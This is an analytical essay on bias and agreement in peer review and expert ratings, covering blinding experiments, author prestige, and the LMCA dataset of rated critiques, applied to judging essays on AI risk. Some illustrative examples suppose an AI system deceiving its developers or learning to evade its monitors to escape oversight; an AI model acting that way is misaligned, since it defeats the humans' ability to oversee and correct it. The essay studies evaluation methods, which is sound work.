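If two panels reviewing the same work make the same mistake, comparing their scores won't reveal it. Researchers look for such mistakes by changing one thing that should not affect the score, such as the direction of a result or the name on the title page, and keeping the rest of the work the same. Nearly all of these experiments used scientific papers. Machine learning researchers have rated a set of readings on AI risk, but the readings differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. Applying the experiments' findings to essays without data is therefore mostly inference.

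### Agreement with the conclusion

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 referees of a behaviourist psychology journal to review a short paper about a fictitious experiment, and 67 replied. The experiment tested whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, which most behaviourists denied. Every copy had the same introduction and methods, but the results and discussion varied. The scores in the table run from 0 to 6.

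| Version of the paper | Reviews | Score for methods | Recommendation | Noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results the referees would like | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results they would dislike | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, discussion they would like | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, discussion they would dislike | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

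A referee with good reasons to expect one result may reasonably suspect an experiment that finds the opposite, so lower scores for unwelcome results are not necessarily biased. The difference in the last column is harder to justify. Mahoney had accidentally written that eight children were divided into groups of three, which is impossible whatever the results. Only 3 of the 12 referees who saw agreeable results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw disagreeable ones. Referees apparently checked the paper more carefully when they disliked its results. But this comparison involves only 26 people, and both it and the difference in methods scores are only just statistically significant.

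Larger experiments have tested a related preference for papers that find an effect over papers that find none. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals read one of two versions of the same paper. They found more errors in the version with no effect and gave its identical methods a lower score. Emerson and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported that 97% of those who read the positive version recommended publishing it, compared with 80% of those who read the other. The preference was weaker in *Metascience on Peer Review*, in which Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz slipped an invented abstract into the submissions to a psychology conference. According to Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, the 127 reviewers scored the version with a significant result about one point higher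 out of 10 (p = 0.039). The closest equivalent in writing about AI risk may be a preference for essays that reach a firm conclusion over essays that conclude nobody can tell.

In the best-known study of how people judge evidence against their own views, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave 48 Stanford undergraduates two invented studies of the death penalty, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other, and opponents rated the study that found no deterrence 1.8 points better. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points.

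Lord, Ross and Lepper also concluded that reading mixed evidence had pushed the two sides further apart, but later studies support this claim much less. They had asked students how much their views had changed. Guess and Coppock got the same pattern with that question, but they report that no replication has found it by comparing people's stated views before and after reading. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence for each side, the views of both supporters and opponents shifted in the direction of the evidence they received. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that real polarization occurs but is uncommon.

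A reader can therefore give an unwelcome argument a poor score and still be swayed by it. A prize panel that collects only scores would miss this. Two readers on opposite sides of the AI risk debate may score an essay's quality 5 points apart even though it shifted both their views in the same direction.

None of these experiments tested whether this bias is stronger when there are no data, but there is some reason to think it is. Mahoney's referees had a methods section that they could have judged separately from the results. Ballantyne and Celniker recommend in *No Peeking* that journals have reviewers assess the methods before they see the results. A reader can't assess an essay on AI takeover this way, because the argument reveals the conclusion and many of its premises can only be judged by how plausible they already seem.

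Two findings suggest that reviewers don't always favor conclusions they agree with. In Mahoney's study, papers with ambiguous data scored slightly worse when their discussion took the referees' side, though the difference may be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues' raters could agree on how strong a critique was even when they disagreed about its conclusion. The bias is probably largest when reviewers give a long essay an overall score, and smaller when they judge a narrow objection that they can hold in mind all at once.

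### The author's name

Reviewers know who wrote the paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) compared the two using a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same institute. A journal editor sent the paper to reviewers with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. The main comparison covered 313 of the 534 reports the journal received. Invitations to those reviewers named no author, so that the name couldn't affect who agreed to review.

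| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

With Smith's name on the paper, reviewers were also more likely to agree that the conclusions followed from the data, and even that the figures and tables were appropriate. These results come from a single paper and an exceptionally famous author. The penalty for being unknown may also be smaller in practice. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were more lenient, and his disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

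In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe a trial at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. They assigned each of 500 papers two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper would otherwise have had a 25% chance of a favourable review, multiplying its odds by 1.63 raises that chance to 35%, and multiplying them by 2.10 raises it to 41%.

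These multipliers may be too high. Tomkins and colleagues used the scores of the two blind reviewers to control for quality, but the correlation between those reviewers was only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers on average, two noisy scores will miss part of the difference, and that part will be counted as bias. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh made this objection in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019). Reviewers also bid on which papers to review, and those who saw authors' names favoured papers from top universities and companies.

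More recent trials avoid the first problem by comparing the scores the same papers received with and without names. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, randomly assigned two blind and two non-blind reviewers to each of 657 submissions to a neuroscience conference. Hiding names narrowed the score gaps between students and senior researchers and between lower-ranked and top-20 institutions. It almost eliminated the difference in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers. According to CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), non-blind reviewers were too pessimistic about students' papers and expected students to give worse talks, but neither belief explained the preference for top institutions.

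Prestige doesn't always help. In Rebecca Blank's experiment with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, which Tomkins and colleagues summarize, blinding had no significant effect on authors from the top or bottom institutions. Authors from the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. Results for gender are weaker still. At WSDM, the estimated multiplier for papers with a female author was 0.78, which was not statistically significant until Tomkins and colleagues combined it with earlier experiments. Uchida found no significant change by gender. In Williams's *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review*, reviewers read real grant proposals under altered names, and the race and gender that the names suggested made no meaningful difference.

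In the oldest and most quoted experiment, from the early 1980s, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from invented institutions. Three were recognized, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. If the journals' verdicts were as unpredictable as those at NeurIPS, each paper would have had about an even chance of rejection, and eight or more of the nine would be rejected only 2% of the time. So luck is probably not the whole explanation. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under their real authors' names, so we can't tell how much the names contributed.

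Prestige can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. Two reviewers who both defer to famous authors will give similar scores, whatever they think of the work. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which reviewers at a computer science conference disagreed more when they couldn't see authors' names. An organiser who looked only at the ICC, a measure of agreement between reviewers, might conclude that blinding had made the reviewing worse. Blinding had a smaller effect on prestige bias than the researchers had hoped.

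An author's name probably sways reviewers more when nobody can check the argument. A reviewer who can't tell whether a premise about superintelligent AI is plausible may take the author's reputation as a reason to believe it, whereas one who can verify a proof has little need to know who wrote it. No published experiment has varied the named author of an essay on AI risk, as Huber and colleagues did with a finance paper, and running one would be fairly cheap.

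### Novelty and the reviewer's own field

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at a medical school and had 142 researchers each score 15 randomly assigned proposals. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel proposals.

The first result is more secure because reviewers were assigned at random, so their nearness to a proposal was unrelated to its quality. Researchers can't randomly assign novelty to finished proposals, so the most novel ones may also have been less well worked out. Other studies give little sign of a general penalty for novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?* looked at submissions to 49 journals and found no strong relationship between reviewers' recommendations and novelty. Elson, Huff and Utz varied whether their invented study was original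 or a replication, and this made no difference to the scores.

It is hard to say whether the absence of data should make reviewers harsher or kinder towards surprising arguments about AI. A surprising experimental result can win over sceptics when somebody repeats it. An argument can't be confirmed this way, so a reader who finds it strange may mark it down. On the other hand, readers of essays often want to learn something, and an argument they have read many times before will not impress them even if it is correct.

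The tendency of reviewers to be harsher on work close to their own specialty seems more likely to apply to essays on AI risk. Someone who has studied deceptive AI for years will know the standard objections to an essay about it, while an outsider may find the same essay fresh and convincing. If a prize panel assigns each essay to the reader who knows its subject best, essays on widely studied topics may face tougher judges than essays on obscure ones.

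### Length, style and other people's scores

Padding can raise a score. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) lengthened NeurIPS reviews without adding information. Other conference participants rated the padded reviews roughly half a point higher on a seven-point scale than the originals. They were judging reviews instead of papers, but a review is closer to an essay on AI risk than most of the works in these experiments are, because it is an argument with no data of its own.

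Better prose helps too. In *Writing Matters* (2024), Feld, Lines and Ross had editors improve the language of papers by economics PhD students. Thirty economists then judged five edited papers and five different papers in their original form. They rated edited papers about a fifth of a standard deviation better and were about 8 percentage points more willing to accept them for a conference. Calling this a bias would be too simple, because readers can follow and check a clear argument more easily. It becomes a problem when the prose is better than the reasoning, and AI models can now supply good prose to anyone. (AI judges also overrate fluent but weak text.)

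One experiment comes close to testing whether style matters more to readers who can't check the content. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two research abstracts, one of which contained an irrelevant equation. The equation tended to raise the abstract's rating, but not among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, who were presumably more likely to see that it was meaningless. This suggests that an essay on AI risk with an impressive but unhelpful model would do best with readers who don't use such models themselves. But when the weakness is an untestable premise, there may be no group of readers who can spot it so easily.

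The evidence on herding, or following other judges, is more mixed. In *Social Influence among Experts* (Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019), 277 medical school faculty scored grant applications and then saw invented scores from other reviewers. They changed their own scores 47% of the time. A much larger trial at ICML, *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), tested for herding by varying whether a positive or a negative reviewer spoke first. Across 1,544 papers and 2,797 reviewers, this had no detectable effect on the papers' outcomes.

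The two results are compatible. Seeing a different score directly prompts a reviewer to reconsider, while speaking first in a discussion adds little influence when the participants have already read each other's reviews. Changing a score is not necessarily a mistake, since another competent reader's opinion is evidence. That opinion should count for more when a reviewer has few ways to check the argument, so reviewers of speculative work will probably change their scores more when they see each other's. But if reviewers have adjusted toward each other, three scores that agree may contain little more information than the first.

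### Blinding in a small field

An organiser can easily hide authors' names, but reviewers may still work out who they are. Ballantyne and Celniker cite a review of studies in which blinding succeeded between 53% and 79% of the time. Tomkins and colleagues mention software that identified who wrote 40% to 50% of anonymous papers, and 80% when the author had published at least 100 papers. Much writing about AI risk first appears online under its author's name, and regular readers would immediately recognize the favourite examples and phrases of a few dozen people in the field. Blinding would presumably fail more often in this field than at a large conference.

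Blinding would also fail more often for well-known authors, because reviewers recognize them more easily than newcomers. Huber and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much of the advantage would remain. With names visible, the gap in rejections between Inoua and Smith was 43 percentage points. Suppose reviewers of a blinded paper always recognized Smith but treated Inoua's paper as anonymous. The rejection rates would then be 23% for Smith and 48% for Inoua, a gap of about 26 points before rounding. If they recognized Smith half the time, the gap would be 13 points. This assumes that recognizing an author has the same effect as reading the name. Even so, imperfect blinding removes a good part of the advantage, mostly by removing the penalty for being unknown.

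Ballantyne and Celniker make a similar reply to people who think blinding is pointless in small fields. They argue that reviewers don't always know who the author is, and that blinding encourages them to be impartial when they don't. A small field may also grow, and newcomers are likely to face bias if reviewers can see names. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, an observational study of 71 computer science conferences, found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see names. Blinding doesn't help every outsider equally, though, because readers can often tell from an essay's vocabulary whether its author belongs to the AI safety community.

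### Whether an author's record is evidence

The more fundamental objection to blind review is that when an argument is hard to check, reviewers should know who wrote it. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) supports this with a mathematical model in which knowing the author's ability helps an evaluator whose own impression of the work is imprecise.

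A standard formula for combining a noisy score with background knowledge shows why:

best estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × expected quality

An author's record matters more when the reader is less reliable. Suppose a reader gives an essay 8, essays in general average 5, and this author's essays average 7. Assume for simplicity that an author's essays vary as much as essays in general. If the reader's reliability is 0.34, the figure for single reviewers of NIH applications, the best estimate of the essay's quality is 6.0 without the author's record and 7.3 with it. If the reliability is 0.9, the estimates are 7.7 and 7.9.

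This is a good argument if reviewers know the author's true average. Ballantyne and Celniker doubt that they do, because published work leaves out an author's failures, and good authors change topics or become careless. The trials so far support them. Uchida followed the neuroscience papers for five years and found that blind scores predicted citations and publication as well as non-blind scores did. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a trial with 530 conference submissions, likewise found that scores with and without names predicted later publication about equally well. These results are stronger than they look, since famous authors get more citations partly because they are famous, and reviewers who could see names therefore had an advantage in predicting citations.

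Neither trial involved speculative arguments, where reviewers have less evidence and, according to the model, should give an author's record more weight. But records are also less informative there. An experimentalist can have a history of findings that other people reproduced. If nobody has been able to check an author's conclusions about AI takeover, the author's reputation for good judgment on that subject consists mainly of approval from earlier readers, who couldn't check them either. Counting that reputation as separate evidence would be a slow form of herding. A record is more useful for the parts of an essay that somebody could check, such as whether the author describes other people's experiments accurately.

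In Taylor and Yildirim's model, evaluators who know authors' abilities set too high a standard for weak authors and too low a standard for strong ones, and blind review becomes more attractive as the reward for acceptance grows. If a prize for speculative essays is large, its size is therefore a reason to hide authors' names, although the speculative nature of the essays is a reason to show them.

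A panel can avoid some of this conflict by having readers score the essays blind before revealing who wrote them. Ballantyne and Celniker suggest a similar procedure for journal editors, called tiered review. Any reader who wants to change a score because of the author's record would have to do so openly. WSDM did something close to this when it revealed the names to everyone before the final discussion. The reviewers who had been blind then changed 41 scores and the others changed 32, a difference small enough to be chance. Learning who wrote a paper seems to have had little effect on reviewers who had already scored it.

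## Expert ratings of philosophical and AI safety critiques

The most direct evidence on how well experts judge speculative arguments comes from a narrower task than reviewing a whole paper or grant proposal, in which they score a single objection to a single text. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen, Alex Kastner and Ethan Perez collected texts that take a position on a conceptual question, added critiques that try to refute them, and rated how well each critique succeeds. They wanted to use the collection, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), to test how well AI models judge arguments. Such a test needs a human standard, so they also had to find out how much human raters agree.

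The positions range from one line to essays of many pages and cover subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Some of the critiques are by people and others by AI models. In September 2025 the dataset had 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings by six people. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had expanded it to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The detailed agreement figures come from the earlier version.

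The researchers mainly argue that experts can rate arguments more easily than conclusions if they see the arguments in context. Two experts might put the chance that advanced AI systems will deceive their developers at 10% and 90%, and each figure would rest on dozens of considerations. If both read the same written argument that such systems will deceive, and the same objection to it, they can judge how much the objection weakens the argument without weighing most of those considerations. The context matters because an objection that refutes a careless version of an argument may not weaken a careful one.

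### What the raters scored

Raters gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true |
| Clarity | A reader who makes an effort can tell what the critique argues |
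| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to an argument |
| Single issue | The critique sticks to one point |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is good in other ways too |

The rubric illustrates centrality and strength with an argument about AI. The position is that AI agents can remember everything and that this makes them potentially very dangerous. A critic replies that a perfect memory doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless agent that remembers a lot. The critique's strength is fairly high because the example may well succeed. But its centrality is very low because the position is only that such agents are potentially dangerous.

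Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives the proportion of the position that it refutes. Suppose the position is that an AI system has a 50% chance of learning to evade its monitors and, independently, its developer has a 50% chance of ceasing to monitor it, so the system has a 75% chance of escaping oversight in at least one of these ways. Refuting the claim about evasion would lower the 75% to 50%, a reduction of one third, so a critique of that claim has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance of evasion, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. Reducing 75% by a sixth gives 62.5%, the same result as recalculating the estimate with chances of 25% and 50%.

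The researchers compare raters on the product of centrality and strength because the separate scores are often ambiguous. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a very important criterion, but the criterion isn't actually important. One rater may think the critique targets the claim that approval voting meets all important criteria, and give it high centrality and low strength. Another may think it targets the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion, and give it low centrality and high strength. Both raters think the critique does little damage, and both products are low.

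Several of the rubric's rules are meant to keep a rater's own views out of the scores. Raters imagine that they had found the position convincing and ask how much the critique would lower their confidence in it. They don't mark an objection down because they already knew it. A critique gains no strength from saying that most philosophers reject a view, or from simply disagreeing with it. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

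The overall score starts from the product of centrality and strength, and raters then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if the reader has to extract it from a confusing text that contains mistakes.

### Four scores for one critique

One position in the dataset is that lack of money doesn't make people less free. It only stops them from using their freedom, because people lose freedom only when someone else actively interferes. A critic compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removes their legs just after birth. Both live with the same constraint for almost their entire lives, so the critic finds it odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk.

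| | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

All four raters also agreed that the critique stuck to a single issue and contained nothing unnecessary. They understood the critique and its target but disagreed about whether the comparison was convincing. Someone who feels that the government took away a freedom that the other person never lost will think the example supports the position. That feeling is close to the position's conclusion, so rating the argument still involved judging who was right. Under the rubric, raters also score a disputed claim's correctness partly by how plausible they find it, so a single difference in intuition could lower three of Cooper's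 scores.

To express the distance between two raters as one number, the researchers take a weighted average of the gaps between their scores:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the raters. For Cooper and Oesterheld, this gives

0.5 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.40

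Kastner and Nguyen differ by only 0.002. If the rater used as the standard scores a critique below 0.5 for clarity, only the clarity and overall scores count, with equal weight, because a strength score means little when nobody can tell what the critic is claiming.

### How closely the raters agreed

Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and three colleagues each rated more than 100 of the same ones. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139 on 209 critiques, Nguyen's by 0.151 on 103, and Kastner's by 0.159 on 127, with margins of error of about 0.02. The ratings from the best AI model at the time differed from Cooper's by about 0.21.

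Raters probably differed by more than 0.15 (one and a half points out of ten) on the scores that matter most. Clarity, dead weight and single issue make up a fifth of the total weight, and raters tended to agree on them in the published examples. If they always agreed on those three, the average gap in the remaining scores would be about 0.17 to 0.20.

The researchers also ran a validation test with more raters, on 52 randomly chosen critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated 43 and Lukas Finnveden rated 23. They scored the critiques without seeing each other's scores. They then spent 7 to 8 hours in two meetings discussing their disagreements, and continued the discussion in writing. They were supposed to change a score only if a reason persuaded them, not just because others disagreed.

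The table shows how far the raters' scores were from the average of everybody's final scores. Each range runs from the closest rater to the furthest.

| | Critiques that all six rated | Whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| After discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |

These distances are too small because the final average includes each rater's own final score. With n raters, a rater's distance from the average of the others is n/(n − 1) times their distance from the average of everyone. That is a third more with four raters and a fifth more with six, so the final distances on the whole test should be roughly 0.07 to 0.09. This correction doesn't change the overall results much.

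The raters had spent a day persuading each other before they produced the final average, and this is harder to correct for. In the imitation NIH reviews, discussion brought the members of each panel closer to agreement, but separate panels still agreed no better than chance. A second group would have to discuss the same 52 critiques separately to show whether Cooper's group was converging on the quality of the critiques or only on a shared view, and no one has tried this.

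Cooper's recheck of her own scores may be the more useful result for other judges. She rechecked the vast majority of them before seeing other people's ratings, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. That is about 70% of her total improvement, even if she ended up the closest of all the raters. She could see AI judges' ratings while rechecking, but felt they helped little compared with looking again. Part of the fall is automatic, since the rechecked scores fed into the final average. The rest suggests that much of her initial distance was occasion noise, which a judge can reduce without a colleague.

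Cooper's first ratings are probably also the best guide to the ordinary ratings in the dataset. She didn't know which critiques were part of the test, and had rated many of them under earlier versions of the rubric. The other raters usually knew they were taking part in a test, so they may have been more careful than normal.

The raters ranked critiques of the same position very well. Whenever a rater put two critiques in the wrong order, the penalty was the gap between their final average ratings, so reversing critiques with averages of 0.45 and 0.43 would give a penalty of 0.02. Initial ratings had an average penalty of 0.007 to 0.024, compared with 0.173 for random ordering in the dataset as a whole. The margins of error are nearly as large as the penalties, and the critiques in the test may have been more or less varied than the rest of the dataset. Still, these raters seldom mistook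 a much worse critique for a better one. The measure only compares critiques of the same position, whereas a prize panel has the harder job of ranking essays on different subjects.

Reaching agreement took a lot of expert time. Four to six people spent 7 or 8 hours in meetings on 52 critiques, which is between half an hour and an hour of expert time per critique. The initial rating of each critique took at least several minutes and sometimes more than 30.

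### What they disagreed about

Differences in interpretation were the biggest source of persistent disagreement among raters. One position text was a blog post by Oesterheld about how people should form beliefs about their own place in the world. Even with Oesterheld among them, the raters debated which of several claims was the post's main conclusion. A critique of one of its starting assumptions could be central or marginal depending on which claim they chose. Raters also disagreed about how much credit to give an AI model when it made a good point but illustrated it with an example that showed a misunderstanding, since it might have made the point by accident.

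Raters also had to decide how much background knowledge to assume. For example, one position is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critic replies that deafening harms the newborn, whereas the selected child would otherwise never have existed. This reply relies on the idea that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. Many people find that idea intuitive, so the critique seems fairly strong at first, but a rater who also considers the standard philosophical objections to the idea will rate the critique lower. The researchers tried to balance these two approaches but did not always agree on how.

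A related problem is judging whether the position's author has already taken an objection into account. In one example, the position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households with compensation. The critic answers that people have a right to choose where they live and with whom. Anyone who proposes relocating households has presumably heard this objection, but the position never mentions it. Cooper gave the critique 0.45 overall, Oesterheld 0.13, Kastner 0.70 and Nguyen 0.40. Oesterheld gave this critique the lowest of the four scores but had given the critique about freedom the highest, so a general tendency to be harsh or lenient can't explain both results.

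This problem must be common in debates about AI risk, where the same objections have circulated for years. For example, a critic might respond to an essay calling for a halt to AI development by pointing out that a halt would delay medical advances. Even if two readers agree on how bad the delay would be, one may say that every supporter of a halt already knows about it, and the other that the essay should have answered the objection.

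Some disagreements came from carelessness. Raters scored correctness by estimating what share of a critique's claims were true, and sometimes they got the share wrong, but they usually settled these cases easily. They found it harder to decide on strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8, where two raters could differ by nearly 0.3 without being able to name a concrete reason.

After discussion, the raters were within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority of critiques that had caused large disagreements. This is not a strict standard, since 0.3 is equivalent to three points out of ten. Three disagreements remained larger than that. In one, raters still found each other's interpretations of the text implausible. The other two were about the conflicting intuitions over freedom and what the housing proposal had already taken into account.

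The researchers found that differences of interpretation caused much more disagreement than clashing intuitions or opposed conclusions did, and they suggest that longer position texts with more background would help. This partly supports their thesis, because more context should reduce disagreement if most of it comes from texts that leave too much unsaid. But the thesis compares arguments with conclusions, and the researchers did not have the same people rate conclusions for comparison. The most direct evidence is that raters came to agree on a critique's strength while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true, but the researchers mention only one such critique.

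### Whose agreement this is

The four main raters built the dataset together and revised the rubric as they went, so they had many chances to develop shared habits that the written rules don't mention. Raters who hadn't worked together would probably agree less when using the same rubric, but nobody has measured how much less.

One person's judgment also dominates the ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques have a second rating and more than half have only one. For most of those, the only rating is Cooper's, and users can't tell whether it is unusual. Cooper rated the critique about freedom 0.35, for example, while three other experts rated it 0.70 or higher. If only Cooper had rated it, users would not have known about that disagreement.

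The researchers expect even ideal ratings to score only about 0.85 on the dataset, because the experts' scores contain noise. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

The ICC is the square of the correlation between one judge's scores and underlying quality, so a ceiling of 0.85 implies an ICC of about 0.85² = 0.72. A single rater's ICC would be somewhat lower, because some of the experts' scores are averages or were given after discussion.

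A separate calculation gives a similar answer. Someone who orders two critiques at random is wrong half the time, so the random penalty of 0.173 means that two critiques of the same position differ by about 0.35 on average. Two raters of the same critique differ by perhaps 0.17 to 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve,

ICC = 1 − (gap between raters / gap between critiques)²

which comes to between 0.67 and 0.75.

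This is about twice the reliability of a single reviewer of NIH applications (0.34), which is surprising if speculative arguments are hard to judge. But the ICC depends on how much the works vary in quality, and this dataset includes many bad critiques. The average overall score is only a little above 0.3. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes an attempt to train an AI model on the ratings, reports 100 critiques with an expert score of 0.1 or less in one test portion of the data alone. Experts can agree that critiques like these are worthless even if they can't agree on which of two good ones is better.

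For example, suppose the ICC is 0.72 and we keep only a set of critiques whose quality has half the standard deviation. The variance in quality falls to a quarter, from 0.72 to 0.18 of the original total, while the noise stays at 0.28. The ICC is then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39, close to the figure for grant reviewers. The real ICC might be even lower, because the raters found scores in the middle of the scale hardest to determine.

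Some of the bad critiques, however, are not obviously bad. The researchers used AI judges to filter the model-written critiques before adding them, so the weak ones that remained tend to be those that AI judges overrate. A human rater may have had to read them fairly closely to see what was wrong.

AI safety and decision theory together made up a small minority of the critiques in the dataset when the researchers first offered to share it, though they planned to add more. The published agreement figures combine all topics. A separate figure for AI from the validation test would mean little, because even if a fifth of the test's 52 critiques were about AI, that would be only about ten.

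It is unclear whether agreement on AI safety would be higher or lower. These raters know the field's debates well and probably have similar ideas of what an informed author can leave unsaid, which would help them agree. A panel that also included people who think AI takeover is a fantasy would not have this advantage. Its members might still agree that a particular objection doesn't address the argument it is meant to rebut, but they would find it harder to agree on objections that depend on how plausible a premise about future AI systems is.

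### Ratings of short arguments

Computer scientists who study argumentation have been collecting ratings of arguments for years, mostly arguments from online debates and student essays. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews 103 such datasets and finds that raters usually agree only moderately. Researchers in this field often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

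*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) provides the standard expert collection, 320 arguments rated on 15 dimensions that cover logic, persuasiveness and contribution to the debate. According to *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), the three raters were all authors of the paper, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. The 2025 review recalculated the figure for overall quality as 0.44, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, even though the raters had devised the criteria themselves.

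| Raters | What they rated | Agreement on overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | Wachsmuth and colleagues' arguments | 0.44 |
| Students new to the task | The same arguments | 0.23 |
| Paid online workers | The same arguments | 0.14 |
| Experts | A later collection of web arguments | 0.25 |
| Paid online workers | The same web arguments | 0.17 |

Even the experts' agreement figures may be too high. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) explains that Wachsmuth and colleagues chose their three raters from a pool of seven because those three had agreed with each other in a pilot study. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives an alpha of at most 0.22 for seven expert raters from the same research.

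Asking a simpler question doesn't necessarily make raters agree more. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) collected 30,497 short arguments of 35 to 210 characters. Ten online workers per argument said whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech on that side, whatever their own opinion. The average kappa was 0.12. Inattention was probably not the main reason for the low agreement, because workers also identified which side each argument was on during the same task, and kappa for that question was 0.83.

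Gretz and colleagues also split the ten workers into two groups of five and found that the groups' combined scores correlated at 0.42. If one worker's reliability is r, averages of five should correlate at 5r/(1 + 4r), which gives r = 0.13, almost the same as the kappa. Workers could still easily see large differences in quality. When two arguments' scores differed by more than 0.75, the workers who compared them directly always preferred the higher-scoring one. When the scores differed by 0.25 or less, they preferred it only 66% of the time.

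Misreading affects ratings of these short texts too. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), which introduced the later collection in the table, describes a post that one rater took literally and considered very weak, while another thought it was ironic and found it highly effective.

An implied reliability of about 0.7 is much higher than any of these figures. LMCA would attribute the difference to context, since its raters judged each critique against a specific text and could ask exactly what it refuted. But those raters also worked more slowly than online workers, with a more detailed rubric and with colleagues who had discussed many earlier cases. The critiques also ranged from excellent to worthless, which raised the reliability. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

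Raters can also agree closely without being philosophers or holding long meetings. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure and Quality* (2024), two raters scored several aspects of quality in 120 school essays, and alpha ranged from 0.77 for relevance to 0.95. School essays probably make few claims whose plausibility adults would dispute, and the raters may have had clearer standards for what a student should be able to do.

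An organiser could also raise agreement by choosing judges who already agree, as Wachsmuth and colleagues did. The 2025 review criticises the related practice of removing raters who disagree with the others, because it treats every difference of opinion as an error. A panel chosen this way to judge whether AI systems could take control from humans might agree closely because it left out one side of the dispute.

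## Many reviewers of the same AI risk arguments

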